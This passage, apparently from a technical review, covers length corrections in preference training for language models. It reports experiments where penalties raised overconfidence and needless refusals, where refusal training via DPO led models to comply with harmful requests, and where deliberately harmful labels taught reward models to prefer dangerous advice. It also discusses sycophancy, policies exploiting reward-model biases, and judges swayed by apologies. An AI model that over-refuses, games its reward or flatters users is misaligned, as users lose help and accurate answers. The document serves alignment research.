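average confidence = (b + ρa) / β

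The terms with ρ appear because the policy stays close to the reference model and so keeps its patterns. If the reference model's long answers tend to be hedged, rewarding length also increases hedging. The table starts with a, b and β equal to 1 and shows what happens when a correction sets a to zero.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Average length, before and after | Average confidence, before and after |
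|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 → 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

Removing the reward for length makes the policy more confident only if length and confidence are negatively correlated. In that case, the reward for length had been lowering confidence, so removing it raises confidence even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed. If the correlation is positive, the same correction makes the policy less confident, so correcting one bias also reduces the other.

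With the negative correlation, answers also end up shorter than the reference model's, although the corrected reward has no length term. The reward for confidence causes this, but a developer might think the correction was too strong. Subtracting twice as much, so that a becomes −1, would lower average length to −1.5 and raise confidence to 1.5.

### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check for changes in the true quality of the answers and in the average of any spurious feature other than length.

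| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection here means any loss of quality without a change in the other features, so it covers more than a preference for short answers. The class of side effect can also depend on which answers the developer used to fit the correction. For example, a correction fitted to people's verdicts may have different side effects from one fitted to an LLM judge's verdicts.

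Oddly, the classification counts a change in either direction. When the correlation in the example is positive, the correction makes the policy less overconfident, but this would still count as substitution if quality did not rise. Most readers would not call that trading one bias for another.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell them apart

The central theoretical result is that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can separate success, substitution and overcorrection. The proof adds true quality, Q, to the two-feature example. The reward is L + C + Q, the correction leaves C + Q, and only Q matters to users. In the test answers, the three features are uncorrelated. Lamparth and colleagues then pair this one reward with four reference models, whose answers differ in how length goes with confidence and with quality. By the same algebra as before, removing the reward for length changes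 average confidence by minus its correlation with length, divided by β, and changes average quality in the same way. With β at 1:

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
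| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test uses the same answers in all four cases, and their scores before and after the correction and their true quality are also the same. Every statistic based on them is therefore the same, including accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Adding more answers or features to such a benchmark would not help tell the cases apart.

Confidence falls in both cases where it changes. If the correlation is −0.5 instead of +0.5, confidence rises by the same amount and the rest of the proof is unchanged, so the result also holds for substitution in the ordinary sense.

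The proof requires test answers from a source other than the reference model. If they come from the reference model and β is known, a developer can weight each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate how the trained policy would behave. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the reference model rarely produces.

Accuracy on preference pairs also doesn't reflect changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score doesn't change which answer in each pair scores higher, but it affects the policy in the same way as doubling β, keeping it closer to the reference model. Subtracting a length term usually changes the spread of the scores, so a length correction can also alter the policy in this way.

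Conversely, measurements on the two policies' own answers do separate the classes. This is true almost by definition, because the classes consist of changes in those measurements. The measurements are hard to carry out in practice, because someone has to measure true quality and decide in advance which other features to track. Finding no substitution rules it out only among the tracked features.

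The same measurements work for DPO, since they need only the policies before and after the correction. The impossibility proof also applies to corrections that act directly on the implicit reward. It does not strictly cover methods that change the loss and retrain, such as SamPO and SimPO, although Lamparth and colleagues expect the same conclusion there.

### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

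In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback and scored its answers with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt (four here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained with four random seeds at each setting.

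They then asked each policy 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. An LLM judge marked the answers against a key. They also gave each policy 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and tested whether it abandons correct answers when a user questions them.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
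|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers abandoned when questioned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

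Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Without the penalty, training barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the later changes. At λ = 8, the changes in length, open-question accuracy, confidence and calibration were statistically significant. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

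Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution because quality fell and confidence rose. The numbers fit that class but do not establish that one bias replaced another. Accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by only 4, so most of the growth in calibration error came from wrong answers. Stating a higher probability does not make an answer wrong, so something else about the penalised policy must explain the drop in accuracy. To connect the two changes, the researchers would have needed to test whether the reward model rewarded confidence in the policy's answers once length was held fixed, and they did not.

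They also did not count how often the policy declined to answer, and more non-answers would lower accuracy too. They consider this explanation unlikely because the grader used an answer key and because rescaling the stated probabilities could not have caused the drop. Neither reason rules out more non-answers, though it would be odd for confidence to rise at the same time.

The strength of the penalty also matters. The clear damage occurred at λ = 8, where the penalty more than cancelled the growth that training would otherwise have caused, leaving answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. The size of that damage is uncertain, since the 95% interval for open-question accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. A penalty of λ = 4 came closest to cancelling the growth, with answers of 188 tokens against 192 at the start, and the signs of overconfidence there were at or near the threshold of significance.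 Lamparth and colleagues suspect that four seeds were too few to detect an effect at that strength, and they may be right.

### Two published corrections on five reward models

The second set of experiments used the two length corrections compared in the previous section. One is the method by Fein and colleagues. The other, an earlier method, fits a single curve of reward against length to all prompts together and subtracts it from the reward. The table shows how subtracting the curve affected each reward model, with correlations measured among answers to the same prompt. The win rate compares the answers the reward model picks with and without the correction, from 64 answers by a small Llama model.

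| Reward model | Correlation with length, general prompts | Correlation with length, mathematics | Length-controlled win rate, general prompts | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
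| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

After the correction, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers to general prompts, and all five favoured longer solutions to mathematics problems. The other method moved the correlation on general prompts towards zero for every reward model without reversing it.

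These results support the claim that a correction can pass the test designed for it and still fail in use. They are not evidence of substitution, because the researchers measured no feature besides length. The effects on quality are small, apart from the 3.6-point drop in AllenAI's mathematics accuracy. They might be larger in a trained policy, because training optimises more strongly than picking from 64 answers.

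### Length and agreement with the user

In the two-feature example, the outcome depends on the sign of a correlation, so it matters whether short answers tend to be more or less sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues looked at 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They kept only posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An LLM judge had labelled whether each response endorsed the poster's behaviour.

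After adjustment for the model and the post, endorsing responses were on average 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 109 to 140), or about 20 words. A plausible reason is that telling people they were wrong takes more explanation than telling them they were right. If so, a length penalty would tend to favour endorsement.

The link depended on how sycophancy was measured. The models had also given a one-word verdict on each post in a separate query, and those verdicts had no reliable association with the length of the longer response. The two measures agreed on 72% of responses. In the abstract on the ICML website, Lamparth and colleagues describe a link that changes direction when human and LLM judges disagree, but the full paper does not report such a reversal.

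Other research is mixed. Training models to sound warmer made them more sycophantic and shortened their answers from 877 characters to 734. But in a study of reward models, a policy trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy became worse on both, which suggests that the two biases are positively correlated. If so, a length penalty might reduce sycophancy. The penalty in the main experiment neither increased nor reduced it, perhaps because the model already gave way so often that it could hardly get worse.

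### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference training, most of which appear to target length at least in part. The reported results were not enough to establish success, by their definition, for any of the 30. Five corrections showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, two of them in the experiments on five reward models. For another 12, studies reported better answers from a trained policy or from picking the best of several answers, but did not track the other features needed to rule out substitution. For the remaining 13, studies did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 methods measured the confidence of the answers.

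The balanced preference pairs of Singhal and colleagues were among the five. Balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy on WebGPT from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Policies trained on the balanced rewards won 57% of comparisons against ordinarily trained policies on Stack, but only 44% on RLCD.

Park and colleagues added a length term to DPO. With β at 0.05, it lowered the win rate on Reddit summaries from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues called this drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Part of the drop may reflect the judge's bias toward longer summaries.

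Most of the survey shows a lack of evidence rather than evidence of harm. A method that improved answers, but whose effect on confidence was never measured, may have had no side effect. Even in the five cases where quality fell, the reported data do not show whether the cause was substitution or overcorrection.

### What a test on safety would have to measure

The evidence that removing length bias strengthens other biases in a trained policy comes mainly from one 3-billion-parameter model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and none of it measures harmful answers. Confident wrong answers to trivia questions are a concern in medicine, for example, but they are weak evidence of whether a policy that gives shorter answers would explain how to make a weapon.

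The survey includes limited evidence linking length corrections to needless refusals. Other researchers retested the length penalty of Singhal and colleagues on three larger models. The policies still deteriorated late in training, and the remaining fault was needless refusal. The researchers gave examples but did not compare refusal rates with those from unpenalised training. A different correction, which trains reward models on rewritten answers, raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points when the reward model picked the best of several answers, but the report gave no margin of error. The reweighted reward model of Wang and colleagues also became more favourable to needless refusals, but they did not train a policy on it.

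To extend the argument to safety, researchers would have to train policies with and without a length correction from the same starting model, using several seeds, and then repeat the comparison from a different starting model. They would test penalties of several strengths, including one that only cancels the growth in length. Each policy would answer harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and requests where only a partial answer is safe. People or a grader independent of the reward model would record refusals, harmful details, warnings, stated confidence, and agreement with false or dangerous premises.

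Refusal cannot be classed as a spurious feature, as confidence was, because declining is part of a good answer to a harmful request, though it is a fault when the request is harmless. Suppose a length penalty raises refusals from 80% to 90% on harmful requests and from 10% to 20% on harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall share of appropriate decisions stays at 85%, so a single score would show no effect.

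## Training on pairs where the safe answer is the short one

Researchers designed the length corrections described above for preference data in which long answers win too often. In safety data, the chosen answer is often a refusal of a sentence or two, and the rejected one is a page of instructions. A correction that restrains verbosity may have a quite different effect on such pairs.

### One refusal under three losses

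Suppose the chosen answer is a 20-token refusal and the rejected answer is a 400-token reply that does what a harmful request asked. Partway through training, every token of the refusal has a log-ratio of +0.05 and every token of the harmful reply has one of −0.05. The refusal's log-ratios add up to 1 and the harmful reply's to −20. The margins are then:

DPO, β = 0.1: m = 0.1 × (1 + 20) = 2.1

LN-DPO, β = 5: m = 5 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.5

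DPO with a length term, β = 0.1 and α = 0.005: m = 2.1 + 0.005 × (20 − 400) = 0.2

When the lengths are reversed, a 400-token safe answer is preferred over a 20-token unsafe one. For example, a user might ask whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the unsafe answer says yes. The table gives each pair's margin m and its weight σ(−m).

| Loss | Short refusal beats long harmful reply | Long safe answer beats short unsafe reply |
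|---|---|---|
| DPO | margin 2.1, weight 0.11 | margin 2.1, weight 0.11 |
| LN-DPO | margin 0.5, weight 0.38 | margin 0.5, weight 0.38 |
| DPO with a length term | margin 0.2, weight 0.45 | margin 4.0, weight 0.02 |

Comparisons within each row matter more than comparisons between rows, because common optimisers rescale the gradient and the weights depend on β. With the β values that Ahrabian and colleagues tried, from 1 to 3.5, LN-DPO's weight would be between 0.41 and 0.48. DPO and LN-DPO weight the two pairs equally. The length term gives the short refusal 25 times the weight of the long safe answer.

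The length penalty also changes the optimal policy. If two safe answers deserve the same reward and one is 380 tokens longer, the penalty multiplies the odds of the longer one by exp(−0.005 × 380 / 0.1), which is less than a hundred-millionth. Real training stops far short of that optimum, but the penalty still pushes the policy towards short refusals and away from long safe answers.

Some safety datasets contain many pairs in which the preferred answer is safe and long. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on multilingual safety training, makes pairs from harmless prompts by preferring a helpful answer to a needless refusal. Most of its harmful prompts yield no pair because the fine-tuned model never complies with them. If the needless refusals are short, a length term would suppress the pairs that teach the model when to answer. Wang and colleagues' reweighting did similar damage to a reward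 model.

There is also little reason to think that short refusals are safer in themselves. Kim and Kim tested their imitation-trained models on four more benchmarks, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Models trained on reasons alone were not consistently more compliant than models trained on reasons plus the stock refusal sentence.

The table is calculated from invented log-ratios and has not been tested by experiment. To test it, researchers could train copies of one model on a mixture of both kinds of pair, using DPO, LN-DPO and length terms of several sizes. They would count harmful replies and needless refusals and measure the length of the safe answers. If the derivation is right, a larger α should reduce harmful replies and increase needless refusals. Training on a control dataset with answers of equal length should produce neither change, because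 the length term would be zero.

### How much of the training reaches the refusal

Almost all of DPO's margin in the example comes from the harmful reply. If the refusal's token probabilities had not changed, the margin would still be 2.0 and the weight 0.12. DPO can therefore give the pair little weight before the model has become any more likely to refuse. Under LN-DPO, an unchanged refusal would leave the margin at 0.25 and the weight at 0.44, so the pair would keep most of its influence.

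Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind Bias Fitting, make this point more generally in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. They show that DPO's effective learning rate for the safe answer shrinks exponentially as its lead over the harmful answer grows. Their alternative uses a loss with two parts. One trains the model to imitate refusals, with a learning rate that doesn't shrink, and the other makes harmful replies less likely. Some training prompts also include the first few tokens of a harmful reply, so that the model learns to stop after starting one. They report much greater resistance to jailbreaks.

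Length normalisation addresses the same imbalance in another way. DPO multiplies each token's gradient term by β times the pair's weight, which is 0.011 here, and only 20 of the 420 terms belong to the refusal. LN-DPO also divides by each answer's length, which gives a factor of 0.094 for a refusal token and 0.0047 for a token of the harmful reply, so the factors for each answer add up to the same total. The length term instead increases the weight of the whole pair, which leaves the refusal with only 20 of the 420 equally weighted terms.

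This supports a claim in *From Threat to Tool* (2025) that SimPO's length-normalised reward is particularly helpful for safety, because refusals are short and harmful replies are long. But the benefit depends on which answer in the pair is shorter. When a long helpful answer is preferred to a short needless refusal, dividing by length makes training push harder on each of the refusal's few tokens than on each token of the answer the model is supposed to learn.

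### Cutting both answers to the same length

A simpler way to balance the two answers in each pair is to cut the longer one to the length of the shorter one. POET, the method Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, does this without changing the loss. In the example, it would keep only the first 20 tokens of the harmful reply. The margin would be 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2 and the weight 0.45, and both would stay the same if the lengths were reversed.

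The researchers trained two models on SafeRLHF, with the safer answer as the chosen one, and tested them on 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. Replacing ordinary DPO with POET raised the share of safe answers from 45.2% to 82.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 78.3% to 87.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

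These are the largest safety gains discussed here from any change of this kind, but a model that refused every request would score 100%. Xiao and colleagues did not test models on harmless requests that sound dangerous or run the safety experiment with SimPO.

They attribute the gain to the opening words, where a refusal and a compliant reply usually differ. Shortening both answers gives those words a larger share of the training signal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a failure that fits this explanation. Three attempts at DPO failed to stop the model from complying with harmful requests. According to the report, DPO's margin measures a preference between two fixed texts, while the model's behaviour depends on the first token it generates itself.

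Equal length may matter as much as the opening words. On general instructions, the Mistral model's length-controlled win rate was 12.9% with DPO and 24.7% with POET. SamPO, which equalises the token counts but samples tokens from anywhere in the longer answer, reached 22.4%. Cutting each answer to half its length, which leaves the lengths unequal, gave only 17.2%. Most of the improvement on these instructions therefore seems to come from equalising the counts. Xiao and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on safety data, where the opening words probably matter more.

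POET also depends on the better answer remaining better after truncation. In three general datasets, a reward model kept the original ranking for 91% to 99% of truncated pairs. In a separate test with SimPO, POET lowered the win rate by 2.8 points on a dataset where 94% of pairs kept their ranking.

Partial answers could be a harder case. Suppose the chosen answer explains in 100 tokens how a class of poisons affects the body, and the rejected answer gives much the same explanation and then a recipe. Cutting the rejected answer to 100 tokens removes the recipe and leaves two nearly identical texts with opposite labels.

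### When training on refusals produces compliance

DPO training on nearly identical answers is dangerous even when the answers haven't been cut. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, and both became less likely to refuse.

The researchers had each model write two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. If only one answer was a refusal, they labeled it as preferred. Otherwise, they used a separate reward model to choose the preferred answer. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts held back from training.

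For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, but both probabilities can fall. Razin and colleagues call a fall in the chosen answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and here much of it went to answers that complied with the prompt.

A smaller experiment shows how this can happen with one-word answers. When the researchers trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. For one model, the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in the worst stage of training.

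Language models represent each word as a list of numbers and score it by how well it matches the model's current internal state. Suppose that "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0), where the first number stands for agreement. Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal state in the direction of their difference, (0.5, −1). The words' scores then change as follows:

| Word | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after one step |
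|---|---|---|---|
| No | −0.5 | 85% | 75% |
| Never | −1.75 | 5% | 1% |
| Yes | +0.5 | 10% | 24% |

"No" has become more likely relative to "Never", so the loss has fallen. But subtracting one negative word's vector from the other's has removed most of the negation, and the remaining vector points slightly towards "Yes". The vectors are invented, but the mechanism comes from Razin and colleagues' analysis.

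For longer answers, they derive a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. Let S_c be the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen answer, and S_r the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = S_c · S_r − S_c · S_c

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The researchers trained models on groups of pairs from general preference data, each group with different scores, and ranking the groups by CHES score exactly matched ranking them by the size of the fall. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the size of the fall.

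CHES is not length-normalised. Because S_c and S_r are sums and most of the products between internal states are positive, the score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer. If all internal states were identical vectors of length one, the short refusal in the worked pair would score 20 × 400 − 20² = 7,600. With the lengths reversed, the score would be 400 × 20 − 400² = −152,000. To avoid this effect when filtering data, Razin and colleagues used a second version with averages, A_c and A_r, in place of the sums:

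length-normalised CHES = A_c · A_r − A_c · A_c

Both pairs then score zero. On the refusal data, the normalised score was generally higher for pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals than for pairs with one of each. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answers also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less.

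The two versions of the score also suggest what length-normalising the loss would do. LN-DPO divides each answer's gradient by its length, and repeating the simplified derivation with this change gives the normalised score times the length of the chosen answer. LN-DPO should therefore remove displacement caused only by the rejected answer being longer. It would not prevent displacement when the two answers are similar refusals, because their averages are similar too. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments used DPO and IPO, which both compare summed log-probabilities, so this prediction is untested.

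The same paper reports that DPO caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals with a separate set of answers, which came from a wider range of models and were labelled by people. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) also reports a good result from pairs of a refusal and a compliant reply. After imitation training and DPO, its Hausa-language models refused every harmful prompt in the test and only 11% of harmless ones. But graders rated 94% to 95% of the refusals as low in linguistic quality, a much larger share than after imitation training alone. DPO trains a model to prefer the refusal to the compliant reply, even if the refusal is badly written.

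### Holding the pair's probability steady

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, try to prevent displacement by adding a penalty to the loss. They first define a length-normalised probability for each answer, p(y) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|), which is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. The penalty is

λ · [ log( (p(y_c) + p(y_r)) / (p_ref(y_c) + p_ref(y_r)) ) ]²

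Here p_ref is the same quantity under the reference model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two answers' combined p is the same as before training. If both answers become less likely, their combined p falls and the penalty pushes it back up. N-DPO adds this penalty to length-normalised DPO, and N-SimPO adds it to SimPO.

Normalisation is especially important for a short refusal. Suppose the reference model gives the refusal's tokens a typical probability of 0.8 and the harmful reply's tokens 0.5. The refusal's total probability is 0.8^20, or about 0.01, and the harmful reply's is 0.5^400, or about 10^−120. A penalty on the total probabilities would depend almost entirely on the refusal, and would discourage making it more likely. With normalised values of 0.8 and 0.5, the refusal's value can rise while the harmful reply's falls. In the worked pair, their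 sum would go from 1.30 to 1.32, which would add almost nothing to the penalty.

In principle, the penalty should also help with pairs of two refusals, since it resists a fall in both, but this is not guaranteed. The geometric means for all possible answers do not add up to one, so probability can still move to a third answer even if the sum for the two refusals stays steady.

Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were these:

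| Measure | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 21.7% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| Change in average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks (points) | −3.3 | +3.0 | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| Accuracy in ranking helpful-and-harmless pairs | 59.6% | 58.7% | 57.0% | 57.6% |

The paper puts N-DPO's relative gain in win rate over DPO at more than 20%, but these figures give 15%. The penalty also did better on AlpacaEval than length normalisation alone. The last row is the closest the experiments come to measuring safety, and it hardly changes. Im and colleagues did not test refusals or harmful requests, so it remains a conjecture that the method would help prevent the failure that Razin and colleagues found.

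### Balanced lengths and harmful labels

None of these corrections helps if the labels favour the harmful answer. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, showed this with two strong reward models. They wrote questions asking for advice, each with a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one, and deliberately labelled the harmful answer as chosen. Each training set had 1,000 pairs, all from medicine or all from finance.

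The answers were close in length. In the medical set, harmful answers averaged 221 tokens and sound ones 235. In the financial set, the averages were 202 and 223. A preference for long answers would therefore have slightly favoured the sound advice.

Before training on pairs where the safe answer was the short one, the Llama-based reward model scored the harmful answer higher in none of 799 test pairs from eight fields. It scored the harmful answer higher in 87.6% of the test pairs after training on medical pairs, and in 97.6% after training on financial pairs. It also did so in fields absent from the training data, including law and home safety.

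The reward models needed little data to learn from harmful labels, and a standard test revealed little of the change. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, the medically trained model's score fell from 96.3% to 85.3%, and the financially trained model's fell only to 89.8%. Balancing answer lengths removes length as an explanation for a bad verdict, but the verdict can still be bad. The experiment doesn't show how often harmful labels occur by accident, and Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on the altered reward models.

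They did train the underlying language models directly with DPO on the same pairs. Measured by length-normalised likelihood, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct preferred the harmful answer in 24.8% of pairs before this training and in 66.8% to 71.2% after it. Yet none of its 800 answers to open-ended questions counted as misaligned. As with the Portuguese model, its preference between two fixed texts was a poor predictor of what it would write.

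### Comparisons of the losses on safety

Very few studies compare DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO on safety data, and no published study seems to test all three on both harmful requests and needless refusals. The comparison by Ahrabian and colleagues comes closest. Their version of SafeRLHF apparently left out pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe, which should have reduced the risk of displacement. But they report only a single overall score, so readers can't tell whether one policy refused more often than another.

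Other comparisons leave out either safety or the normalised losses. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, found that only LN-DPO improved on the starting checkpoint, ahead of DPO and SimPO, but that result concerns overall performance, not refusals. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced the loss of that name, found that dividing by length helped DPO significantly in only one setting, where the preference data had a strong length bias. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) covers safety, but it compares DPO with four other variants and includes neither LN-DPO nor SimPO.

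Such a comparison should include general preference data as well as refusal pairs, because ordinary DPO can weaken refusals a model has already learned. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports this for DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Refusals of harmful prompts fell by an average of 9.1 percentage points in a model whose pretraining ended with web text, and by 6.8 points in one whose pretraining ended with safety-related text. The falls were less than two points on AdvBench, but 15.5 and 11.7 points respectively on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of over-refusal. Voters may have preferred longer answers, or may have preferred help to a refusal. Repeating the training with a length-normalised loss and with a length term would help show how much of the fall is due to length.

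## How much length sways graders of safety

A direct test of 11 LLM judges found no general tendency to rate the longer of two answers as safer, and most of the judges that reacted to longer wording marked it down. Such a tendency would make short refusals lose comparisons they should win, and LLM judges now supply many of the safety verdicts used in training and testing. Clinicians did tend to pick the longer of two medical answers, but they were choosing the better answer rather than the safer one. Classifiers that label one answer at a time have other problems with length, which depend on how they turn a text of any length into one verdict.

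### Eleven judges asked which answer is safer

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts on child sexual abuse material, other sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Five chatbots answered them, which gave 2,303 pairs of answers, half of them on child sexual abuse material. The judge chose the safer answer in each pair or called a tie.

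To vary length, the researchers told Command R to reword answers more verbosely while keeping the meaning and adding no new information. They also tried other changes that should not affect safety, such as adding an apology before an answer or an offer of further help at the end. They measured the effects in two ways.

The tie test paired each answer with an altered copy of itself. The two are equally safe, so a good judge should call a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy wins minus the percentage that the original wins. A score of −25 could mean that the original won a quarter of the time and the rest were ties, or that the judge never called a tie and favored the original 62.5% to 37.5%. A score of zero shows only that the two versions won equally often.

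The win-rate test used pairs of answers from two different chatbots, as in an ordinary comparison of models. The researchers altered all of one chatbot's answers, measured how many points its win rate changed, then did the same for the other chatbot and averaged the two results. In both tests, they had each pair graded in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer shown first.

The table gives the results for longer wording and for the apology, in percentage points. The last column shows how often each judge agreed with human annotators on the unaltered pairs.

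| Judge | Longer wording, tie test | Longer wording, win rate | Apology, tie test | Apology, win rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | +8 | 0 | +66 | +6 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | +1 | 0 | +48 | +12 | 66% |
| Command R+ | 0 | 0 | −2 | +1 | 62% |
| Command R | +8 | −1 | −49 | −8 | 62% |
| Mistral Large | −5 | −1 | +39 | +1 | 68% |
| Mistral 8x7B | −22 | −2 | +40 | +5 | 65% |
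| Claude 3 Sonnet | −5 | 0 | +46 | +4 | 70% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −12 | −1 | +67 | +10 | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −25 | −1 | +97 | +15 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | −14 | −1 | +83 | +13 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | −9 | −1 | +76 | +12 | 69% |

Seven of the 11 judges favoured the shorter version in the tie test. Command R, one of the two judges that most favoured longer wording, had written the longer versions, and judges may favour their own text. In the win-rate test, longer wording changed each judge's win rate by less than 2.5 points. Win rates varied by up to 0.6 points between identical runs, so most of these shifts are barely larger than noise.

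The effects are smaller in the win-rate test because the two answers usually differ in safety. Suppose a judge gives each answer a safety score and adds a small bonus for an apology. The bonus decides every verdict when the answers are identical except for the apology, but when they come from different chatbots, it changes a verdict only if their safety scores differ by less than the bonus. The win-rate result therefore depends on which models the researchers compared. The tie test is the better guide when the answers are very similar, as they may be for two versions of one model trained with and without a length correction.

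Judges that agreed often with human annotators could still be swayed by the apology. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators most often and still had a 66-point preference for the apology, while Command R+ was the least affected by it and had one of the two lowest agreement rates. Part of the disagreement between judges and annotators may come from their instructions. When two answers were equally safe, the researchers encouraged annotators to choose the higher-quality one but told the judges to call a tie. The annotators' labels therefore record some preferences about quality, possibly including length, as judgments about safety.

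### What the longer wording changed

Lengthening an answer can change how harmful it is even if it adds no facts. In the paper's example, an answer promotes the conspiracy theory that aircraft spray the public with chemicals. The original calls the evidence "clear", while the longer version calls it "irrefutable" and has about twice as many words of propaganda. A judge could reasonably rate the longer version less safe, so some of the negative scores may reflect content rather than length.

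The scores also combine different kinds of answer. A judge that favoured longer refusals by 20 points and marked down longer harmful replies by 20 points would score zero if there were equal numbers of each. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give only one overall score per judge, so a score near zero doesn't rule out a length bias among refusals.

The judges' instructions may also have reduced the effect of length. One of the two worked examples showed a 37-word answer beside a 61-word rewording of it, with "Tie" as the correct verdict, which is nearly the same task as the tie test on longer wording. Neither example covered apologies. Without this hint, the judges might have reacted more to length, so the contrast between length and apology is probably somewhat exaggerated. Even with the hint, GPT-4 Turbo's score for longer wording was −25.

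The apology and the closing offer of help make a fairer comparison, since neither had a worked example. In the paper's illustrations, the apology adds ten words and the offer nine. GPT-4 Turbo's score was +97 for the apology and −14 for the offer, while GPT-4o's scores were +83 and 0. The additions were almost the same length but had very different effects, so the judges were responding to their content. An apology usually comes with a refusal, and a judge that has learned this association will rate a harmful answer as safer when it begins with "I'm sorry".

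All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current judges. Reward models, at least, have changed, since several newer ones penalise padding that an older one rewarded.

### Juries of judges

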